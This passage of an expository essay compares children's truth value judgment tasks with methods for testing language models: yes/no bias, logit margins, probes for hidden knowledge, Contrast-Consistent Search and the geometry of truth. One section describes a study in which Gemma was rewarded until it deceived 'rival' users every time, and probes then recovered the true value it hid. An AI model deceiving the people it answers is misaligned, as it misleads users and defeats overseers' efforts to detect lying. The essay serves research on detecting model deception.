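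The other 30 combinations used the letters A and B, with B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With these letters, the larger models sometimes ranked the items backwards. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it was higher for the false item in 97% of true–false pairs. The model must have distinguished the items to do this, but it had apparently attached the letters to the wrong answers. Moving the cut-off left accuracy near 50%.

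Feeding Kermit a cookie or a rag is an arbitrary response too, and a child could mix up the two in the same way. Warm-up items would reveal this, since the experimenter already knows the right answers. Likewise, if a model gets almost every easy item wrong, the researcher should suspect that it has mixed up the labels before concluding that it lacks the knowledge.

The source of the small model's bias is less clear. Training to follow instructions can't be the original cause, because the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before its makers trained it that way. Such training may still teach models to be agreeable, much as young children may say yes partly to please adults.

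### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons by comparing a probe with the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO. If the margin has a high AUC, the model is miscalibrated, and a better cut-off or a few examples should help. If the margin's AUC is near 0.5 but the probe does well, the verdict is concealed. The model computes it, but the margin doesn't reflect it, so only somebody with access to the internal states can recover it. If both are low, the verdict is absent, or at least no simple probe can find it. By this standard, Qwen3-0.6B's problem is mainly miscalibration, with a small amount of concealment.

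The researchers also tested whether the probe was detecting logical validity by removing the premises. Nobody can judge whether a conclusion follows from premises they haven't seen, so a probe that detects validity should fall to chance, 0.5. The probe scored 0.817 without premises, 0.828 with the premises of a different argument, and 0.962 with the right premises. Much of its success therefore came from the conclusion alone, probably because many of the false conclusions sound odd. Foils made by negating the conclusion were especially easy to spot (0.933 without any premises). Foils that swapped who did what to whom were a much better test. On these the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is good evidence that it was detecting something about the argument.

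The researchers also built a task in which false items sound no odder than true ones. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model is asked whether it ends at a stated position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little knowledge to elicit. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

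Villuri and colleagues conclude that probes add little once a researcher has the margin. The probe's advantage on the short paths (0.118) is some evidence against this, since it was larger than in the logic task even though the foils were better. Their models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and all of the material is synthetic and in English. It is not yet known whether the probe's advantage keeps shrinking in larger models or on less tidy questions.

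### Do models know more than they show?

Several earlier studies found larger gaps between what a probe can detect and what a model outputs. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had models generate free-form answers to questions and trained probes to predict which answers were correct. For one 7-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best logit-based method. The researchers also generated 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. For some kinds of error, such as when the model gave many different answers, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

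When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on, however, it rarely did better than the logits. They concluded that models have several separate signals of truth for different skills. Villuri and colleagues found that in their test of freely written conclusions, ten visible features of an answer, including its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. Their small models often failed by writing fragments, which readers could recognize as wrong without a probe. Visible features may not predict correctness as well for Orgad and colleagues' trivia answers, but this is worth checking.

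In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge more strictly. For each question, they collect many correct and incorrect answers and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. A method's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal states scores clearly better than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

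The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe scored 40% higher on average than the best output-based method (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and the correct "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero. When the researchers asked Gemma whether each answer was true, it scored "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" equally. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked first a correct answer that the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

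Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, and a bias that raises every answer's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. A badly placed cut-off therefore can't explain these results. In Villuri's terms, this would be concealed knowledge.

The comparison does favour the probe in one way, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the output-based methods didn't. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this can matter. Probes on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, were more accurate than the models' answers on three datasets. But after the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe on two of the three.

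Liu and colleagues also asked whether it makes sense to say that a model "lies" when a probe contradicts it. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only in CREAK, a set of true and false statements. GPT-J judged 50.4% of the CREAK statements correctly, and the probe 71.0%. A model with a strong response bias would also score close to 50%, so some of the apparent deception here may be due to a misplaced cut-off. Liu and colleagues thought that a better prompt might change the CREAK results substantially.

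Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, replies more directly to Villuri and colleagues. A bias towards one answer can hide a model's ability to tell true items from false ones, but it can't make the evidence for "true" stronger on false items than on true ones. When a model's margins are worse than chance, something other than the cut-off must be wrong.

Laubrock tested six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models did not use this information in their answers until after assistant training. In another test, the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes did well, but the models' answers often ranked the texts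 the wrong way round, and assistant training made the answers worse on average. The negation result is harder to dismiss than the German one, because simple word counts also separated the German texts. The probes in that test may show only that the information was in the text, not that the models recognised it.

How much a probe adds depends heavily on the question. It added almost nothing to the larger models' margins in Villuri's logic task, but much more for obscure facts. For negated statements, it accounted for nearly all of the margin in some of Laubrock's models.

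Another limitation of the margin is that it measures what the model is going to answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the margin while a 4-billion-parameter model worked through short arithmetic problems. It usually settled 17 to 31 words or word-parts before the verdict appeared. It settled on the verdict the model went on to give, even when that verdict was wrong.

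### An earlier dispute about grammar

Researchers had already argued in *PNAS* about a yes bias in language models. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, and repeated each question ten times. Half of the sentences were grammatical. The models were right 57% of the time and said yes 75% of the time, and they often changed their answers when a question was repeated. Dentella and colleagues saw these results as a reason to doubt that the models had learned the rules of grammar as people do.

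Their totals are enough to calculate d' and the criterion. All three models have a low d', between 0.45 and 0.64, but the criterion varies much more, from −0.26 for text-davinci-002 to −1.30 for text-davinci-003, which said yes 89% of the time. The models were about equally bad at telling the sentences apart and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected to asking models whether a sentence is grammatical, because a model might follow the rules of grammar without knowing what "grammatically correct" means. Linguists avoid asking three-year-olds whether a sentence is good for the same reason. Hu and colleagues instead paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The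 models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence nearly every time, except with clauses nested inside other clauses, where people also did badly.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that the people in the original study had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When they gave the models the same two options, the yes bias disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than the people. But the two older models stayed near chance, so removing the bias was not enough to reveal any knowledge in their yes/no judgments.

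In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) answered that this held people and models to different standards, because the people had judged one sentence at a time. They looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but the best one sorted only about 60% of the sentences correctly.

Both results can be right. A sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, so a short ungrammatical sentence can easily be more probable than a long grammatical one. Comparing two nearly identical sentences cancels these effects, but applying a single cut-off to all sentences doesn't. The bias in Qwen3-0.6B was similar enough across items for one number to correct it, but here each sentence needs its own correction.

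Leivada and colleagues are right that choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one. Still, Gordon and Chafetz also scored their children on pairs of questions, and few linguists would say that this disqualified the result. Success on such pairs shows that a model is sensitive to the rule, but not that it can report whether a given sentence breaks it.

### Which way current models lean

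Newer studies don't support a general yes bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models leaned towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a preference for the word "No" and, separately, a preference for negative judgments. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no.

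If a model leans towards "no", Crain and Thornton's rule of making "no" the informed answer would produce false evidence of knowledge. Before using the rule, a researcher has to measure the model's bias with the same wording as in the real test.

Unbalanced tests also distort scores. In one set of questions in the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, a disproportionate number of the correct answers are "yes", which raises the scores of models that lean towards yes. Newer models have less of this bias and tend to score lower as a result. Looking at true and false items separately, as Gordon advises, would expose the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* does this by taking the lower of a model's accuracies on the two kinds of item, so a model that always says yes gets zero.

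In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas, asking each model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" 80% of the time and yes to "Do you oppose?" 60% of the time. It endorses the action in 80% of its answers to the first question and 40% of its answers to the second. The difference between these rates, 0.4, measures its bias towards "yes". Their sum minus one, 0.2, measures its opinion with that bias cancelled out. Mehrani and Peterson's mix of positive and negative questions separates bias from opinion in much the same way.

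On this kind of measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", out of a maximum of 1. Most of this came from the word itself, and the rest from the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias on ordinary yes/no questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B and balanced the letters and their order, it had a bias of 0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question. A check that used only ordinary yes/no questions would have missed this. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one bias of this sort, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

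### When the provider hides the logits

Most of these corrections need the model's logits, which some providers don't expose. Without them, a researcher has roughly the same access to a model as a linguist has to a child, but can ask thousands of questions, far more than a child would sit through.

Researchers can give worked examples or restrict the reply to two options without special access. They can also pair each true item with its foil and ask which one is right, which removes the cut-off as long as they balance the order of the two items.

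Repeated sampling can partly replace the margin. Qwen3-0.6B always answered YES because Villuri and colleagues had it always give the more likely word. Their figures suggest that if it instead chose each word with the probability its logits imply, it would answer NO to a typical true item about 3% of the time and to a typical false item about 7% of the time. A few hundred answers per question would usually be enough to see the difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, might reduce the number of answers needed, but *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found in a test of factual questions that changing the temperature altered the models' discrimination as well as their criterion.

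Another approach is to vary the strength of the evidence across questions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) plots a model's rate of yes answers against an evidence score. The steepness of the curve takes the place of d', and the point where answers change from mostly no to mostly yes takes the place of the criterion. This requires questions with a known amount of evidence, which are easier to write for some subjects than for others.

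A researcher can also avoid yes-or-no questions, as Gordon did when he asked the Kadiweu children "who said it?" Huang had models state their decisions on moral dilemmas in their own words, and a second model, the judge, recorded which option each reply chose. About 97.5% of the replies made a clear choice. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never recorded opposite choices. The recorded choices also matched the models' numerical ratings of the same actions, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, these results show that the method is consistent but can't show that it recovers the truth.

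All of these methods help with a miscalibrated model, but they can't distinguish concealed knowledge from absent knowledge. That takes a probe, and training one requires access to the model's internal states.

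## Scenarios in which knowledge and ignorance give different answers

A probe can detect a judgment that a model's answers don't show, but researchers still have to check that the judgment is about truth. Linguists face a similar problem with children, who may tell the puppet Kermit that he is wrong for reasons unrelated to grammar. Using equal numbers of true and false items doesn't prevent this. The best protection is to write the story so that a child who knows the grammatical rule and a child who doesn't will answer the same question differently.

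### The best jumper

The standard example comes from Crain and Thornton's book *Investigations in Universal Grammar* (1998). RoboCop judges a jumping contest between the Troll, Grover and Cookie Monster. The Troll has a real chance of winning, but RoboCop says Grover is the best jumper and gives him the prize. The Troll disagrees and says that he himself is the best jumper. The puppet then tells the child, "He said that the Troll is the best jumper."

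In this sentence "he" c-commands "the Troll", so by Principle C the two can't refer to the same character. An adult takes "he" to be RoboCop, who said that Grover was the best jumper, and so judges the puppet to be wrong. A child without Principle C can also take "he" to be the Troll. The sentence then means that the Troll called himself the best jumper, which is true, so this child has a good reason to say that the puppet is right.

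The experimenter could have changed whether the Troll boasts and whether RoboCop picks him. If the Troll had kept quiet and nothing else had changed, the sentence would be false on both readings, and any child who followed the story would reject it. If the Troll had boasted and RoboCop had agreed, it would be true on both, and every child would accept it. Neither story would show whether a child knows Principle C. In a fourth version, RoboCop picks the Troll and the Troll says nothing. This separates the two readings, but the informed answer is now "yes", so a child who says yes to everything would seem to know the rule.

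The story includes RoboCop's announcement about Grover to meet the condition of falsification, which requires that a sentence the child should reject is clearly false in the story. If RoboCop had handed over the prize without speaking, the puppet would still be wrong, but the child would have to notice what RoboCop had not said. With the announcement, the child can point to what RoboCop said.

Gordon's general requirement is that the story supply an interpretation that fits the incorrect grammar and leads to the opposite answer from the correct grammar. Ideally, both interpretations are also equally prominent before the child hears the sentence. If RoboCop dominated the story, a child who doesn't know the grammatical rule might think of him first and reject the sentence by luck. If the Troll's boast were by far the funniest moment, even a child who knows the rule might accept the sentence.

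Gordon admits that it isn't obvious how to make two readings equally prominent, and sometimes one story isn't enough. Crain and McKee, for instance, needed children to accept the sentence about the lion and the chickens. A bias toward saying yes makes that easier, so they also needed the hamburger sentence, which children had to reject.

The mosquito-bite story comes closer to equal prominence, because both pairs of characters have a part in the scratching. Bert and Grover turn down the offer of help because of the condition of falsification, and their refusal makes it clear that RoboCop and the Ghostbuster didn't scratch them.

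Crain and Thornton were defending the position, as Drozd (2004) describes it in *Learnability and linguistic performance*, that even young children know such constraints but do badly in some experiments because the task makes other demands on them. They design their stories to reduce these demands and to make adult-like answers easy to give. The best-jumper story also makes the wrong answer easy to give, which addresses the reasonable worry that such stories help children too much. A child who rejects the sentence anyway gives more convincing evidence of knowing the constraint than one who had no alternative.

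### How often a guess looks like knowledge

The number of characters affects what counts as chance. In Gordon's example of the monkey washing himself, a child who guessed which of four animals the sentence was about had a 25% chance of being right, compared with 50% for a child who picked an answer at random.

In the jumping contest, the same kind of guess helps the child. The sentence is true only if "he" is the Troll, so a child who picks one of the four characters at random will reject it 75% of the time without knowing Principle C. Such a child has a 24% chance of rejecting it five times in a row, compared with about 3% if the chance of each rejection were 50%. It takes eleven rejections in a row to bring the probability of guessing below 5%. Gordon recommends only about 8 to 10 items for two-year-olds and younger three-year-olds, so no single child of that age could pass such a test.

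The real baseline for this story is probably between the two numbers, since "he" is unlikely to refer to Grover or Cookie Monster. A researcher can pool many children's answers and compare the total with 75%, or write a story with only two characters.

Gordon also warns about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' small movements. An experimenter who knows the right answer can give it away by a glance, a facial expression or a change in tone. Gordon advises experimenters to practise the odd sentences until they sound as fluent as the normal ones, and to look at the child, not the toys, while waiting for an answer. Otherwise, children could get every item right by watching the experimenter's eyes.

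### What a probe can learn instead of truth

A probe can't pick up cues from an experimenter, but it can rely on anything in the model's states that correlates with truth. If "true" and "widely believed" coincide on every training sentence, as in the SmartVault problem, adding more sentences of the same kind won't help. The researcher needs sentences on which the two differ.

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) added "not" to sentences to create cases where knowledge and ignorance give different answers. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B, a language model from Meta, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes did well on new subjects. But when the researchers changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of the six probes did worse than chance. The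 probes still did poorly on negated scientific facts after the researchers added 550 labelled negations about companies, and the positive versions of the test sentences, to the training data.

A probe that was merely confused by "not" should have been right about half the time, but these probes scored below chance. They may have picked up something like whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, which suggests that the positive statement is true and its negation false, so a probe that treats this association as a sign of truth would get the negation wrong.

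Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have matched truth on their training data, including "true and easily verified online" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". Researchers can rule out some of these with better data, but not all, because they can only train on sentences they can label. "France is hexagonal" would be a useful test of which property a probe has learned, but it is hard to label.

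### Contrast-Consistent Search

An earlier, influential proposal used no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other properties share. For example, if the answer to "Are cats mammals?" is yes, it isn't no. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for something in the model's states that has this structure.

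CCS first turns each question into two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal state for each. The most obvious difference between the two states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. They then train a probe that gives each text a probability of being true. If the two probabilities are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the probe tries to minimise the average over all questions of

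L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that is unsure, since otherwise it could give every answer 0.5 and have no loss. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Across five models, it was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after the researchers corrected the cut-off. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was encouraging because CCS seemed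 to find the model's knowledge even when its answers got worse.

A weakness of the formula is that, for any question, the loss does not depend on which answer is correct. For example, giving "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.01, and swapping the two probabilities produces the same loss.

Burns and colleagues knew that the method couldn't tell which of its two groups was the true one, so they scored it by whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which means a CCS probe can't score below 50%. But the loss also stays the same if a probe's answers are swapped on only some of the questions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for *any* way of sorting the questions into two groups, some probe has the lowest possible loss and reports only which group a question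 is in. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe could compute it from the model's states. Whether either is true depends on what is most prominent in those states.

Farquhar and colleagues took positive and negative film reviews and added a prominent word, either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, after each prompt. They then trained CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, on the states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance, and many of them instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

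In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual sentiment. In another version, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics.

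These experiments follow Crain and Thornton's rule. Alice's stated opinion was random, so it agreed with the review half the time, and the researchers could tell which of the two a probe was following. However, they point out that Alice's opinion still coincides with whether two words in the prompt match. The prompt contains "Alice thinks it is positive" and ends with "positive" or "negative", so the probe may only be comparing those words. Separating this from Alice's opinion would take another set of items, perhaps with the opinion worded differently.

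Farquhar and colleagues report that an ordinary probe trained on labelled reviews worked well in all their experiments, because the labels depended on the reviews, not on Alice. But they doubt that better consistency rules could fix a method that doesn't use labels. Anyone with coherent beliefs will say that cats either are or aren't mammals. A model that has learned to predict what different people write probably represents many people's beliefs, and each of these sets of beliefs could satisfy the rules as well as the model's own.

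Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with probabilities. The probabilities that a sentence is and is not "true and commonly believed" always add up to 1, so this property passes the CCS test too. When they tried CCS on plain statements and their negations, the loss was very low but the accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In two of the three layers they tested, their more complex probes had learned which statement contained the negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages to hide this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains more generally that the subtraction is meant to remove the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

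### Statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to using labels and focused on designing the statements. They wrote sets of simple, uncontroversial statements, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and paired each set with its opposite. The 1,496 statements about cities each had a negation, and the 1,980 statements that one number is larger than another had a matching set with "smaller". Another set contained no facts, only text that ended in either the most likely next word or the 100th most likely. This let them check whether a probe was detecting truth or just likely text.

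For each set, they looked at the direction in the model's states that leads from false statements to true ones. In LLaMA-13B, the directions for cities and negated cities were at right angles, though they should have been about the same if they depended only on truth. The directions for "larger" and "smaller" were nearly opposite.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that each direction mixes truth with something else, and a little algebra shows how this could happen. Let **t** be the direction for truth and **a** the direction for another property, such as whether the city and country belong together. In "Zagreb is in Croatia" both are present, and in "Zagreb is in Japan" neither is, so the direction from false to true is **t** + **a**. With "not", the true statement is the one whose city and country *don't* belong together, and the direction becomes **t** − **a**. If **t** and **a** are perpendicular,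 the product of the two mixtures is

(**t** + **a**) · (**t** − **a**) = |**t**|² − |**a**|²

If the two properties are equally strong, the product is zero and the mixtures are at right angles. If **a** is stronger, the product is negative, and a probe trained on the positive statements will tend to rank the negated ones backwards. This would explain Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance scores. It also fits the "larger" and "smaller" sets, if the model mostly represents whether the first number is bigger. Adding the two mixtures cancels **a** and leaves only truth, so it makes sense to train on statements and their opposites together.

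Doing so improved the probes' accuracy on other kinds of statement. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were at least 92% accurate at classifying translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text generally did badly, which is fairly good evidence that the better probes weren't just detecting plausible sentences.

A later study attributed more of the failure to the models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. In the stronger models, the four kinds of probe tested gave similar results. Bao and colleagues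 conclude that weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth.

Any AUC above 0.5 counted as a success, so a probe could succeed and still be of little use. But the two explanations are compatible. In the algebra above, a stronger model might have a larger **t** relative to **a**. A probe trained only on positive statements would then work for negations too, even though its training data hadn't separated the two properties.

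Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on single statements, worked on more complicated material. The probes worked on statements joined by "and", somewhat less well on statements joined by "or", and also on multiple-choice and trivia questions. Llama's own answers to the trivia questions were right 55% of the time. The probe accepted four-fifths of these answers, and 64% of the accepted ones were right. In the multiple-choice test, wrong answers to earlier questions in the prompt had almost no effect on the probe.

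None of this rules out that the probes detect what is widely believed rather than what is true. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably detect an overlap between facts and what people generally accept, because the models learned from what people wrote. Negating statements or joining them with "and" doesn't separate truth from common belief, since people who believe a statement also reject its negation.

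### When truth and the expected answer are the same

The answer a model is supposed to give can also coincide with the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change every time. If L means 0 and K means 1, the model should answer K to an ally and L to a rival.

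With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a researcher who trains a probe only on conversations with allies can't know whether it detects the truth or the expected answer. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Training only on rivals doesn't help either, because the expected answer is then always the opposite of the truth, and the labels for one are the labels for the other reversed.

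In conversations with rivals, the expected answer (0 or 1) is always the opposite of the true value, so a probe's AUC for the expected answer is 1 minus its AUC for the true value, whatever the model is doing. For example, if a probe trained on allies has an AUC of 0.2 for the true value in these conversations, it has an AUC of 0.8 for the expected answer.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, for playing the game well, and it learned to deceive the rival every time. In its final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true value when the user was a rival. A probe that is wrong almost every time is as informative as one that is right almost every time, so the low AUC does not show that the model had learned to hide or erase what it knew. When Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, its AUC was 1.000.

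The second probe isn't the first with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would work on rivals and fail on allies. A simple probe also couldn't get the right answer by adding up the expected answer and who is asking, because it has to follow the expected answer in one case and reverse it in the other. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the second probe saw about twice as many examples, including labelled ones with rivals, and Jayabahu didn't test it with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that the true value could still be recovered, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two properties.

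Four other models or training runs that learned to deceive nearly every time gave similar results, with AUCs between 0.000 and 0.056 for the probe trained on allies and 1.000 for the one trained on both. Two others deceived the rival about half the time. This looks like partial success, but Jayabahu examined the two values separately and found that these models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value was. In these models, the probe trained on allies had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 and didn't reverse. Aliasing therefore means that the researcher can't tell from the training data which property a probe will follow, but it doesn't determine which one the probe follows.

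The researcher can't settle this by testing on more allies either. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. One probe, trained with the first wording, had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. Probes trained separately for each wording had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the first probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the one trained for that wording had an AUC of 0.080. Someone who trained a new probe every time might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth under certain instructions, even though its states still contained it.

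Reusing an old probe isn't always safer. A probe trained on values stated in the prompt had an AUC of only 0.282 when Jayabahu applied it to values that Gemma had to work out, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000.

If the prompt states that the flag is 1, a probe may only be finding a copy of that "1", which is another reason to make the model work out the value. Jayabahu therefore wrote prompts in which one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and a rule specifies which comparison makes the value 1. The rule and the position of the larger number both varied, so neither alone was enough to determine the answer. The study by Villuri and colleagues used false endpoints in the ant's maze for a similar purpose. In Gemma, values stated in the prompt were readable by layer 4. Values the model had to work out stayed at chance through layer 16 and became perfectly readable later, as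 one would expect if the model was computing them. But the models deceived rivals only about 55 to 65% of the time in this version, so the clearest result still comes from the game where the prompt states the answer.

The same ambiguity can affect probes trained on examples in which a model is told to be honest or to lie. Researchers often label these examples by the instruction, assuming that the model obeyed. If it lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 80% of the time when told to lie, then with equal numbers of each instruction the labels match its behavior in (90% + 80%)/2 = 85% of cases. Researchers can use the other 15% to test whether a probe detects lying or only the instruction to lie, which they couldn't do if the model always obeyed.

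### Four kinds of item

Jayabahu's game needs only four kinds of item to separate the truth from the expected answer:

| Who asks | True value | Expected answer | Score if the probe follows the truth | Score if it follows the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |

On the first two rows, both probes have an AUC of 1 for the true value. On the last two, the first probe has an AUC of 1 and the second has an AUC of 0. With equal numbers of examples from all four rows, the second probe's AUC is 0.5, because its successes with allies cancel its failures with rivals.

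If 90% of the items involve allies, a probe that follows the expected answer has an overall AUC of 0.9 for the truth, even though it is wrong about every rival. The researcher should therefore report the results for allies and rivals separately. The researcher should also use each kind of item with both letter codes, so that the probe can't succeed by predicting a letter.

The same table works with "widely believed" in place of the expected answer, but its last two rows are harder to fill. They require true statements that people reject and false ones that they accept, and the researcher has to know which are which. This is possible for common misconceptions, or for a staged theft that the researcher watches while the human judges see only a doctored video. A probe that passes on such items is less likely to be a small human simulator, which reports what people would believe. But somebody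 can still check the staged thefts, and a probe could behave differently on a theft that nobody understands.

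## Making "no" a reasonable answer: felicity in children's tests

A child can know the grammar, follow the story and still say no for a reason the experimenter never considered. The best-known case involves the word "every". An experimenter shows children a picture of three farmers, each feeding a donkey, and a fourth donkey that nobody is feeding, and asks, "Is every farmer feeding a donkey?" Many children say no and point to the spare donkey.

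Some children still answer this way at nine, so either they take a long time to learn what "every" means, or they know what it means and something about the question leads them to the wrong answer. Linguists have argued about this for decades, and their debate made the condition of plausible dissent a standard part of the truth value judgment task.

### What the spare donkey might mean

Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget reported the error in 1964, with shapes instead of farmers. *A New Pragmatic Account of Quantifier-Spreading* (Rakhlin, 2007) describes how they showed Swiss children blue circles, blue squares and red squares and asked whether all the circles were blue. The children often said no and pointed to the blue squares. Inhelder and Piaget concluded that the children took the question to be whether all the circles were all the blue things. On that reading, the answer is yes only if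 the two sets are the same (A = B), whereas adults only require the circles to be a subset of the blue things (A ⊆ B).

That explanation doesn't apply to the farmers. Lidz points out in *Quantification in Child Language* that the two sets in "Every girl is riding an elephant" are the girls and the elephant-riders. A child who needed them to be the same would object to a boy on an elephant, but not to an elephant without a rider. William Philip found nearly the opposite in 1995. One group of children in his study rejected "Every boy is riding a pony" 56% of the time when there was a spare pony, but accepted it almost every time when the extra figure was a girl riding a pony.

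Philip proposed that children have a different grammar for "every". For an adult, the word applies to boys, and the sentence is true if each boy is riding a pony. For a child, it works more like "always" and applies to events, so the sentence means roughly that in every event involving a boy or a pony, a boy is riding a pony. When a child with this grammar looks at the farmers, she finds three events in which a farmer feeds a donkey and one in which a donkey just stands there, so she answers no.

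It is less clear why the girl on her pony didn't bother these children, since her ride also involves a pony and no boy. She did bother another group, whom Philip called perfectionists. They rejected the sentence 58% of the time because of the girl and 85% of the time because of the spare pony. In later work by Thomas Roeper and colleagues, some children rejected "Every dog is eating a bone" because the picture also contained a rabbit with a carrot. To cover such answers, Philip had to extend the rule to events involving anybody the child notices.

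A child with a grammar like this also has to unlearn part of it. If she has both the adult meaning and an extra one, whatever adults say will fit the adult meaning, so she will have no reason to drop the extra one. Meroni, Gualmini and Crain (2000), in *A Conservative Approach to Quantification in Child Language*, raise this problem for a related theory. Minai, Ito and Royer (2023), in *Comprehension and processing of the universal quantifier in children, adolescents and adults*, still saw no convincing account of how children would drop the extra meaning.

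### A reason to ask

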